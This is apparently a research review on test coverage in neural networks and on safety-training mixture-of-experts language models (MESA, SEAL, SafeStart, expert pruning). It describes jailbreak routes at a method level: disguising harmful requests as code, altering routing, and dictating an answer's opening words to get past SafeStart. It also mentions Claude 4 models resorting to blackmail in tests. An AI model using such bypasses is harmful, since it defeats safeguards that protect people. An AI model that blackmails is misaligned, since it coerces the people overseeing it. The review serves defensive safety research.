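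Running more tests on a finished network can raise its test coverage but doesn't change the network, so it isn't obvious why coverage should correlate with robustness. The results for retrained networks are more relevant to alignment training. Retraining raised coverage but did not necessarily make the networks more robust.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard methods for generating adversarial images to raise coverage deliberately. They added a term that evens out the activity within a layer, which activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. By varying the method, the strength of this term and the layers it applied to, they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They tested eight networks, each of which recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a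 car.

They then correlated neuron coverage with three qualities of the test suites, reporting 64 results for each. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with fooling the network in 2 of the 64 results and a negative one in 33. The counts were 1 and 44 for how natural the images looked, and 3 and 21 for how evenly the network's answers spread over the possible categories.

Some of this is to be expected, because a method that has to both fool the network and even out its activity will often do worse at fooling it. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, but they don't claim it is useless. Their results are weaker evidence about test sets that people assembled for other reasons and measured for coverage afterwards.

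The main defence since then has been that better measures would work where neuron coverage failed. Yuan and colleagues designed NLC, the measure based on covariances, to meet eight requirements, and in 2023 they reported strong results for it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC breaks two basic rules for a coverage measure, because its value can fall when a tester adds a test and can depend on the order of the tests. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 on one test and 10 on another, its variance is 25, but adding a third test with an output of 5 lowers the variance to 16.7. Kim and colleagues also question how the original experiments decided which test sets should score higher.

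### Coverage and errors in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models ranging from BERT (110 million weights) to Llama-2 7B. Most tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. A failure in these tasks is a wrong label, so the study doesn't measure harmful answers.

The main experiment used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, with small edits made to them. One edited set contained only texts that the model now got wrong, and the other only texts that it still got right. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made it wrong. A measure that tracks errors should rise much more when a tester adds the set the model got wrong than when they add the other. The table gives the increase in percentage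 points for the group of models that includes Llama.

| Coverage measure | Edits that leave the answer right | Edits that make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Neuron coverage rose about twice as much for the errors as for the harmless edits, but only in this group of models. Averaged over all 33 combinations of measure and model type, coverage rose by 4.6 points with the harmless edits and 4.8 with the errors. Ren and colleagues put the average gap at 0.32%. The gap is small, but it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons they could test. NLC fell every time they added the texts the model got wrong, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues'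 objection.

Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of different texts with sets made by repeatedly editing a small sample, and the coverage measures ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 cases. When the sets differed in how balanced their categories were, the measures ranked them correctly in 30 of 33 cases.

Coverage also helped a little when it guided a search for errors. Random edits produced errors in 15.9% of 10,000 texts. The rate was 20.5% when the search built on edits that raised any of three coverage measures, and 16.0% when it used neuron coverage alone. The guided search generated the same number of texts as the random one but needed extra time to calculate coverage, so random editing might have found as many errors if it had run for just as long.

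Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage is useful for assessing simple diversity but largely ineffective at revealing errors. This suggests that developers can use coverage to tell when the prompts in a safety evaluation are too similar, but not to reliably find the prompts that make the model fail.

A result from Zhou and colleagues seems more encouraging. They counted the active neurons in each attention layer and trained a small classifier on these counts to tell ordinary queries from jailbreaks. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and several sets of queries.

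But the classifier's labels describe the query, not the model's response. A jailbreak that the model refused has the same label as one that worked. Two of the three models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training to bypass, yet the classifier was still right 95.2% and 91.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% on Llama-2-7B-chat. It was probably responding to the unusual form of the prompts, many of which wrap the request in a template. When it used Pythia's neurons, it also mistook about 18% of the ordinary questions in one set for jailbreaks.

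Many unusual inputs are harmless, and a plainly worded request can still get a harmful answer. Testing whether coverage predicts failures would require comparing jailbreaks that worked with similar ones the model refused. Ren and colleagues made this kind of comparison for classification errors, and most of the apparent effect disappeared. For jailbreaks, some evidence favours RACC, the measure designed for safety tests. It selected more of the successful attacks from a mixed pool than the neuron measures did.

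### Where the analogy with code breaks down

We learn less from running an expert once than from running a line of code once. A line such as `d = 0` does the same thing every time, but an expert might push one token towards a refusal and the next towards compliance.

This difference is one of degree. In the program from the first section, running the line `print(10 / d)` wasn't enough to reveal its fault either. Testers can count finer items, such as ranges of inputs or combinations of parts, until almost every input counts as new.

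One visit also does very little to test an expert. Suppose that *n* typical harmful requests pass through it and the model answers all of them safely. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

After one safe answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 95%. After 300 safe answers, it could be as high as 1%. This is another reason to require a minimum number of visits, and in a test a visit should count only if someone judged the answer. Software testing has a similar problem, because a test can run a line of code without checking the result. Even 300 safe answers are weak evidence about attacks, since an attacker's requests are not typical.

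A developer can also meet a coverage target with useless data. Ordinary Wikipedia text may reach every expert, but it doesn't teach a model to refuse anything. Counting only harmful requests and their refusals would rule out such text, but the developer could still fill the gaps with odd rewordings of a single request. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' study, pursuing coverage directly produced unnatural images. It is safer to choose data for its content and use coverage afterwards to look for gaps.

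Low coverage is still informative. If no test runs a line of code, the test suite can't catch a fault in that line. Inozemtseva and Holmes still recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program. Similarly, if no harmful request reached an expert during a safety evaluation, a good overall score gives no direct evidence about how the model handles harmful requests that do reach that expert.

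Such an expert may still be safe, but the developer can use the gap to decide where to test next. For example, counting how much of the alignment data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models involved tools would not have shown that the models would resort to blackmail, but it would have given Anthropic a good reason to test them in workplaces with tools.

### An experiment to settle the question

The important question for alignment training is whether higher coverage makes a model safer on routes that training never used. This is hard to answer by comparing datasets, because developers usually raise coverage by adding different text, which might improve safety for other reasons. An experiment could avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and controlling which routes training uses.

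The researchers could start with OLMoE's weights from before alignment training, split the 64 experts in each layer into two halves, and train two versions on the same safety examples in the same order. Version A could use only the first half of the experts, while Version B would alternate between the halves from one batch to the next. Both versions would have 32 experts per layer available for each batch, but training could reach at most half of all the experts in A and potentially all of them in B.

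The researchers would then give both versions new harmful requests, some disguised, and force the tokens along routes that mix experts from the two halves. Neither version would have used such routes in training. Harmless requests on the same routes would show whether a version had learned to refuse everything.

If B gave fewer harmful answers, its higher coverage would be the likely reason. If the two models did equally well, safety must have carried over through the attention layers and the trained experts, and developers would have less reason to increase coverage.

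The researchers should also test routes that use only experts from the first half. A should do at least as well as B there, since those experts had about twice as much training in A. If B is safer even on these routes, the alternation has probably made the model less dependent on particular experts, and the result on mixed routes would be hard to attribute to coverage. Distinguishing an unsafe-response rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 700 requests per version, and each version would need several training runs because results vary between runs.

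Developers don't normally force routes, so a second experiment should test something they could do in practice. The researchers would choose three training sets from a large pool of paraphrases: one that reaches many experts, one that reaches few and one chosen at random. All three would have the same underlying requests, number of examples and total length. This experiment resembles Chen and colleagues' comparison in software and would show whether selecting data for coverage works better than selecting it at random.

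It is unclear whether anyone has run either experiment. The closest published studies each omit part of the design. *Less is Enough* raised feature coverage with the number of examples fixed, but the examples that raised coverage also differed in content. Sun and colleagues tested altered routing without varying the coverage of the training data. Liang and colleagues varied which experts they trained, but did not test whether training more of them makes a model safer on routes it has never used.

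## Can training be made to reach more pathways, and at what cost?

The most direct way to give rarely used experts some safety training is to override the router, sometimes replacing a selected expert with a random one while the model trains on safety data. Developers could also add a coverage objective, a term in the loss that falls as safety data spreads over more experts. Researchers studying attacks on routing suggested both ideas in February 2026, after finding that changing the routing in a few layers could turn refusals into harmful answers. They left both for future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested either since.

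### Random routing and coverage objectives

Random replacement needs almost no extra computation, because the number of experts that run stays the same. DeepSeek-MoE-16B has 64 routed experts in each layer. If the program swapped one chosen expert per layer for a random one on a tenth of the safety tokens, even an expert that the router never picks would process about one safety token in 640. After about 1.3 million safety tokens, that expert would have processed 2,048, which is also the number of dimensions in its input.

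The router would usually give the random expert a weight close to zero, so that expert would get almost no training signal. The program should instead give it the weight of the expert it replaces.

A coverage objective could reuse the load-balancing loss from pretraining, but apply it only to safety data:

$$L_{\text{cov}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here *N* is the number of experts in the layer, $f_i$ is the share of safety tokens that expert *i* receives, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert on those tokens. With four experts and one selected per token, the loss is 1 if the router uses them evenly and 4 if it sends every token to one expert with probability 1. This objective retrains the router, so harmful requests would also take new routes after deployment, whereas random replacement can leave the router unchanged.

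Training that reaches an expert doesn't necessarily fix it. The attention layers and shared experts also learn from every example, so the model might learn to refuse no matter which experts run, which would still be useful. LayerSkip relies on a similar effect when it drops layers at random during training.

The main danger is needless refusal. If training routed only the safety data randomly, the model could learn to treat the resulting disruption as a reason to refuse. The closest evidence is a control experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which training randomly chosen experts stopped the targeted jailbreak but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Training should therefore route harmless examples randomly too.

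### The case against training the rarest experts

Sun and colleagues also want to spread safety over more experts, but their method, MESA, avoids the ones that run least. They give two reasons, each with a theorem: sending more traffic to a rarely used expert requires large changes to the router, and altering such an expert harms the model's general ability.

The theorem about routers concerns an expert that the router picks with probability $p_i$. It asks how far the router's weights $\phi$ must move to change the routing by a fixed amount, measured as a KL divergence of $\delta^2$. For a small change $\Delta\phi$, the divergence is approximately

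$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\phi^{\mathsf T} I(\phi)\,\Delta\phi \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,p_i\,\lVert\Delta\phi\rVert^2$$

where the matrix $I(\phi)$ measures how sensitive the routing is to each weight, and *C* is a constant. The factor $p_i$ appears because changing the score of an expert that almost never runs hardly affects the probabilities. Setting the divergence to $\delta^2$ and rearranging gives

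$$\lVert\Delta\phi\rVert \;\ge\; \delta\sqrt{\frac{2}{C\,p_i}}$$

By this formula, an expert with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs a change ten times as large as one with a probability of 1 in 100.

However, the approximation is accurate only for small changes, and bringing a rare expert into regular use takes a large one. For a router that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the required change can be calculated exactly. To reach a probability of 1 in 10 while the other scores stay fixed, an expert at 1 in 100 needs its score raised by 2.4, and an expert at 1 in 10,000 needs 7.0. That is about three times as much, not ten, because the required increase grows only logarithmically as the starting probability falls. Sun and colleagues also derive a logarithmic requirement, but they treat the square-root formula as the stronger constraint.

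The theorem isn't an objection to random replacement in any case, because that method doesn't need the router to choose the expert. It aims to make a rare expert behave safely if an unusual request reaches it, and the router can still choose that expert rarely.

The other theorem concerns damage to general ability. If training changes the weights of expert *i* by $\Delta\theta_i$, the expected increase in the model's loss on general text is at most

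$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert^2\;\bar p_i\,\Lambda_i$$

Here $\bar p_i$ is the share of general text that uses the expert. $\Lambda_i$ is the greatest curvature of the loss around the expert's current weights, so a high value means that a small change can raise the loss steeply. A rare expert has a low $\bar p_i$, which by itself would make it safer to alter. Sun and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that curvature grows faster than use declines:

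$$\Lambda_i \sim \bar p_i^{\,-\gamma}, \quad \gamma > 1$$

The product $\bar p_i\Lambda_i$ is then proportional to $\bar p_i^{\,1-\gamma}$, which goes to infinity as use goes to zero. They reason that an expert with little training data settles where the loss is sharply curved, because varied examples haven't smoothed out the curvature.

The risk a rarely used expert carries depends on γ. An expert used a hundredth as often as another carries 100 times the risk if γ is 2, but only a tenth of the risk if γ is 0.5, in which case the rarest experts would be the best ones to train. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so the damage may be small even when the limit is high. An expert that runs on one token in 100,000 can directly spoil only that token, although attention may pass the error on to later ones.

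Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned groups of frequently and rarely used experts separately, and report that training the rarely used ones did more harm to general ability. They attribute part of this harm to the router sending more safety-related inputs to those experts. That part would come from the change in routing rather than from the experts' new weights, so keeping the routing fixed during training might avoid it.

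### How MESA chooses experts

MESA ranks the experts by how often they run on a mixture of 500 safety examples and 500 general ones. An expert's rank *f* goes from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used, and its cost is

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

The squared term heavily penalizes the rarest experts. The other term mildly penalizes the busiest ones, which Sun and colleagues regard as already well aligned and likely to become overloaded. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite they set α to 20, which puts the lowest penalty at rank 20. The penalty is 1.3 times that minimum for the busiest expert, 1.5 times at rank 50, 23 times at rank 90, and more than 2,000 times at rank 99.

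Next, MESA uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as cheaply as possible. The quantity here is responsibility for safety. MESA looks for the allocation π that minimises

$$\langle \pi, C\rangle + \varepsilon\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P)$$

The first term multiplies each expert's share of the responsibility by its cost and adds up the results. The second term keeps the allocation close to *P*, the experts' measured use in the original model, and ε sets how strongly. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts from $P_i\,e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$ for each expert and rescales these values until the rows and columns have the required totals.

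For example, suppose ε is 1, one expert has a use of 0.2 and a cost of 1, and another has a use of 0.05 and a cost of 0.5. Their starting values are 0.074 and 0.030, so MESA favours the more heavily used expert even though its cost is twice as high. Both their cost and their low use therefore put rare experts at a disadvantage.

MESA then trains the experts with the largest allocations, which are about 250 of the 1,664 routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15%) and about 610 of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B (10%). By comparison, Sun and colleagues trained 15 experts when they tested the *SAFEx* method. But ordinary fine-tuning, which MESA is meant to improve on, can update every expert that its data reaches, so it has higher training coverage than MESA.

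The routers train at the same time, with different targets for the two kinds of input. For a harmful request, the target is the original model's routing shifted towards low-cost experts. For an ordinary request, the cost is zero, so the target is the original routing itself. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{OT}}$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on safe answers and $L_{\text{OT}}$ is the KL divergence between the target and current routing.

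### What MESA achieved

On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA raised safety on WildJailbreak from 43.40% to 90.90% and the GSM8K score from 55.95% to 66.11%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised safety to 77.70% but cut the GSM8K score to 16.15%.

MESA's safety advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depends on the jailbreak. On Strata, a set that includes requests disguised as coding tasks, MESA scored 95% and ordinary fine-tuning 92%. On PAIR, an automated attack, MESA scored slightly lower, 73.5% against 75.1%. The *SAFEx* method also raised the same model's GSM8K score, to 63.46%, so the gain in mathematics isn't specific to MESA. Three MESA runs that used different samples to rank the experts had a standard deviation of three points on WildJailbreak, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

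MESA raised Qwen3's safety score on WildJailbreak from 75.3% to 97.65% but lowered its scores on some other tests. Its score fell from 75.6% to 69.4% on one coding test and from 54.0% to 49.5% on a set of hard science questions, while its GSM8K score stayed above 96%.

Sun and colleagues also trained different parts of each model separately, including all the experts at once. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak and the GSM8K score.

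| What training changed | DeepSeek, safe | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Qwen3, safe | Qwen3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Routers only | 60.2 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| All experts | 83.0 | 8.3 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| MESA's chosen experts | 76.2 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 36.7 |
| Chosen experts and routers | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
| Full MESA, with routing targets | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

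Training all the experts made both models much safer but ruined their mathematics. This is the strongest evidence that reaching every expert damages a model's other abilities. Training only selected experts preserved most of DeepSeek's ability but very little of Qwen3's, where nearly all of the recovery came from the routing targets. Those targets may work by correcting the drift that occurs when changed experts alter the input to later routers, which then send ordinary requests to unfamiliar experts.

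The table has no row for training all the experts with the routing targets. That combination might keep most of Qwen3's ability, which would mean that the loss of ability comes from disturbed routes rather than wide coverage. Sun and colleagues tested several other shapes for the cost function on Qwen3, and its GSM8K score stayed between 95% and 97% with all of them, but none favoured the rarest experts. On DeepSeek, training the highest-cost experts together with the routers gave a GSM8K score of 45%, compared with 61% for MESA's choice and 9% for all experts.

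The training settings matter too. MESA's learning rate was 0.0001, a hundred times that of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in the same comparison. GRPO could update every weight, and it made Qwen3 much safer with no significant loss in mathematics, but it barely helped DeepSeek. Training that can reach all the experts therefore doesn't have to severely damage a model's other abilities, though nobody has shown that it works well on both of these models. Commercial developers also mix mathematics and code into their training data, which would further protect those abilities.

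### Safety in the coding experts

A model that learned to refuse in ordinary conversation may refuse less reliably when a request activates the experts it uses for code. Sun and colleagues found that the experts used most for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, overlapped by less than 7% with those used most for their mixture of safety and general data. In Qwen3, the top experts for programming and for StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, overlapped by less than 3%. Disguising a harmful request as a programming task could therefore activate experts that chat-based safety data seldom activates.

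After MESA, the overlap between the programming experts and those used for Strata rose, reaching 23% in DeepSeek. This shows that coding-style jailbreaks now use more of the programming experts. Sun and colleagues also infer that these experts had learned to refuse, but the overlap alone doesn't show that. Restoring the experts' original weights and repeating the test would show whether they had become safer.

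Developers could also reach these experts by writing some safety examples as code, with matching harmless examples so that the model doesn't start refusing to program. The router would still choose the experts, and training would reach the ones that a disguised request would use. This might avoid much of the damage caused by forcing unfamiliar text through an expert.

### Training the experts that always run

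SEAL trains adapters only on the shared experts, which every token passes through whatever its route. Meng and colleagues train them with direct preference optimisation on 41,251 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The adapters contain 20 to 36 million weights, at most 0.25% of each model.

SEAL makes safety less dependent on the route without extending training to more routes. In the earlier example with a refusal threshold of 4, SEAL would raise the always-active parts' contribution from 2 to 6. The model would then refuse on every route, including those through experts with no safety training.

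Meng and colleagues tested this by disabling the routed-expert neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives unsafe-response rates before and after SEAL. The last two columns show the worst result from four versions of this attack.

| Model | Plain requests, % | Jailbreaks, % | Plain requests, routed experts damaged, % | Jailbreaks, routed experts damaged, % |
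|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 39.4 → 14.8 | 67.1 → 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 74.2 → 13.8 | 88.1 → 54.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 48.0 → 25.5 | 58.2 → 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 5.9 → 13.2 | 38.2 → 49.1 |

SEAL made every model safer when the routed experts were intact, though jailbreaks still succeeded 24% to 58% of the time. When the routed experts were damaged, it made Qwen1.5 and DeepSeek much safer but Qwen3.5 less safe. Meng and colleagues suggest that the shared expert in Qwen3.5 is too small to compensate for the damage, since it has 512 neurons per layer, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5. Size may well matter, but four models are too few to establish that, and size alone doesn't explain why training made the damaged Qwen3.5 less safe.

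Average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 0.7 points. None of those tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, an obvious risk when an adapter that makes refusal more likely runs on every token. SEAL also offers limited protection against someone who can retrain the model. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the DeepSeek model answered 86.5% of harmful requests with SEAL and 94.1% without it.

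Meng and colleagues justify their choice partly by the density of safety neurons, which was only somewhat lower in shared experts than in routed ones. But the densities would probably be similar whether or not the experts contribute equally to safety, because each neuron is compared only with others in the same expert. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if the gap between its average activity on harmful and harmless prompts is more than two standard deviations above that expert's mean gap, and some neurons in almost any expert will pass this test. If the gaps were random noise with a normal distribution, about 4.5% would pass, which is more than the usual share of 1% to 3% that Meng and colleagues report.

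A direct comparison on Qwen1.5 is better evidence. Training three routed experts per layer, with roughly as many adapter weights as training the shared experts, reduced unsafe answers to plain requests from 27.5% to 22.2%. Training ten per layer reduced them to 18.8%. A variant of SEAL that also protects existing safety neurons reached 13.1% by training only the shared experts. The routed experts were at a disadvantage because Qwen1.5 picks only four of 60 for each token, so each processes less than 7% of tokens on average. The result shows that the shared expert is an efficient place to add safety, but training all 60 routed experts might have reduced unsafe answers further.

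Adding three routed experts per layer to the shared ones cut unsafe answers to plain requests further, to 8.2%. But it raised unsafe answers to jailbreaks to 61.8%, from 56.5% with the shared experts alone.

Many models, including OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have no shared experts, but their attention layers process every token, so a similar method could train adapters there. Marbut and colleagues found signs that more of the refusal behaviour lies outside the expert layers when the prompt includes safety instructions. At the opposite extreme, Hashemzadeh and colleagues built a system that relies entirely on the router for safety. They describe this system as "one routing choice away from collapse".

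### Using only pathways that training covered

Developers can also stop a deployed model from using pathways that nobody has trained or tested. This is fairly simple for adapters and tools. An operator can allow only one adapter at a time, and only if it passed a safety test, and can block any untested connection between tools. The equivalent in an MoE model is expert pruning, which permanently removes some experts.

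Pruning still leaves an unmanageable number of routes. Removing a quarter of the experts in DeepSeek-MoE-16B leaves 48 per layer, which gives 12,271,512 ways to choose six. Over 27 layers, that allows about 3 × 10¹⁹¹ routes, down from 4 × 10²¹². Although pruning can guarantee that every remaining expert received safety training, some combinations of experts may not have.

Pruning a quarter of the experts also creates new routes, because the router replaces each missing expert with the next-ranked one. Suppose the removed experts handled only 5% of the routing. Each token is routed to 162 experts in total, so on average about eight of those selections would change, and almost no token would keep its original route. Any safety test run before the pruning would then have covered a different set of pathways from the one the pruned model uses.

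The loss of ability from removing experts varies widely. Lasby et al. (2026), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion weights, with almost no loss in coding ability. They removed the experts that contributed least, judged by the router's weights and the size of the experts' outputs. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-30B on a company's multilingual tasks. Removing a quarter of the experts did little harm outside text generation, but removing half lowered scores by 22 points on writing descriptions and 25 on email templates. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports that removing 19% of the experts from Qwen3-30B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 28.5%. Storing the weights at about four bits each raised it by only 0.7%.

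These methods keep the experts that matter most for performance, which may not be the ones with the most safety training. To restrict the model to pathways that safety training reached, a developer would have to rank experts by how much safety data updated them and remove the lowest-ranked. If that data were mostly chat, many of the coding experts would be removed, and the model would lose coding ability that users want.

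There is less evidence about refusals. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* found that, in Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B, the effects of removing or merging experts depended heavily on the amount of safety data. Merging gave the least stable results, and lowering the precision of the weights was generally more stable. *RAZOR* (2026), which introduces another pruning method, warns that removing experts can change safety behaviour even when overall task scores are preserved. It also notes that agreeing with the original model on safety questions doesn't prove that the pruned model is safe.

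Many evaluations of pruning use the word "safety" for tests that don't show how a model would respond to a harmful request. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) groups tests of gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement under safety, bias and ethics. In one set of results, removing half the experts at random raised the moral-judgement score from 52.9% to 56.8%, while most other scores fell sharply. A model can therefore improve on such a test even when pruning has damaged it generally.

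Compression may make models less safe by shifting their refusal direction. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that pruning often shifted this direction, while lower precision mostly preserved it, and that models with a shifted direction became less safe. However, the safety test included only models whose direction had changed, so it can't show that models with an unchanged direction stayed safe.

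### Restoring the full model at the start

Restricting a model to trained pathways works best when developers know which pathway alignment training used. They know this when a model is run with fewer experts than usual, because training always used the full number. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that running fewer experts made three models less safe, mainly through its effect on the prompt and the first generated tokens. Their method, SafeStart, uses the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the smaller number.

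With SafeStart, the three models' unsafe-response rates changed by −0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, while without it they rose by 6.6 to 18.4 points. The researchers then kept every setting fixed and tested 889 new requests. The reduction alone raised the rate by 21.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 in OLMoE. With SafeStart, the increases were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points.

SafeStart sacrifices little speed. When the system handled eight requests at once, running fewer experts made generation 15% to 28% faster, and SafeStart kept at least 85% of that gain. With 128 requests at once, running fewer experts saved hardly any time on most models, because the requests together used almost every expert anyway. An operator handling that many requests on those models can run the full model instead.

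SafeStart's protection ends after the eighth token, so a prompt that delays the decision can get around it. When a jailbreak dictated the opening words of the answer, the model Ling-lite became 12.5 points less safe with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points when the number of experts was reduced without it. SafeStart also isn't designed to make a model safer than it was with all its experts, and Qwen1.5-MoE answered nearly half of the jailbroken requests even with all of them.

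### Comparing the strategies

Remedies for other kinds of pathway involve similar choices. Layer-wise PPO trains on outputs from layers that alignment had missed, and SafeDepth trains a router to avoid unsafe patterns of skipped layers. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA limit how far an adapter can move a model away from its aligned behaviour. The table compares the main strategies for MoE models and includes SafeDepth as an example for layer-skipping models. Model sizes are total numbers of weights.

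| Strategy | What it changes | Evidence on safety | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing or a coverage objective | Which experts process safety data | No known test | Unknown, with a risk of needless refusals | None |
| MESA (Sun and colleagues) | 10% to 15% of routed experts, and the routers | Safe answers to WildJailbreak rose from 43% to 91% and from 75% to 98% | Up to 6 points on one coding test | 30 billion |
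| RASA (Liang and colleagues) | Experts used more under jailbreaks, then the routers | Most of the gain remained on the old routes | Often needs training on each kind of jailbreak | 47 billion |
| SEAL (Meng and colleagues) | Adapters on shared experts | Fewer unsafe answers in four models, but not always with damaged routed experts | At most 0.7 points of average ability; effect on harmless requests unknown | 35 billion |
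| Expert pruning | Which experts remain | Unpredictable changes | From almost nothing to 25 points on some tasks | About 1 trillion for ability, 30 billion for safety |
| SafeStart (Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues) | How many experts run at the start | Removed most of the harm from running fewer experts | Up to 15% of the speed gain | 17 billion |
| SafeDepth | Which layers run | Unsafe answers to WildJailbreak fell from 47% to 30% | Still much less safe than running every layer | 8 billion |

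The models in the safety experiments are small by current standards. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert in the largest DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, would process about 1.6% of the safety tokens, compared with 9% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Training each expert on as many safety tokens as in the smaller model would take about six times as much safety data, or a method that overrides the router more often.
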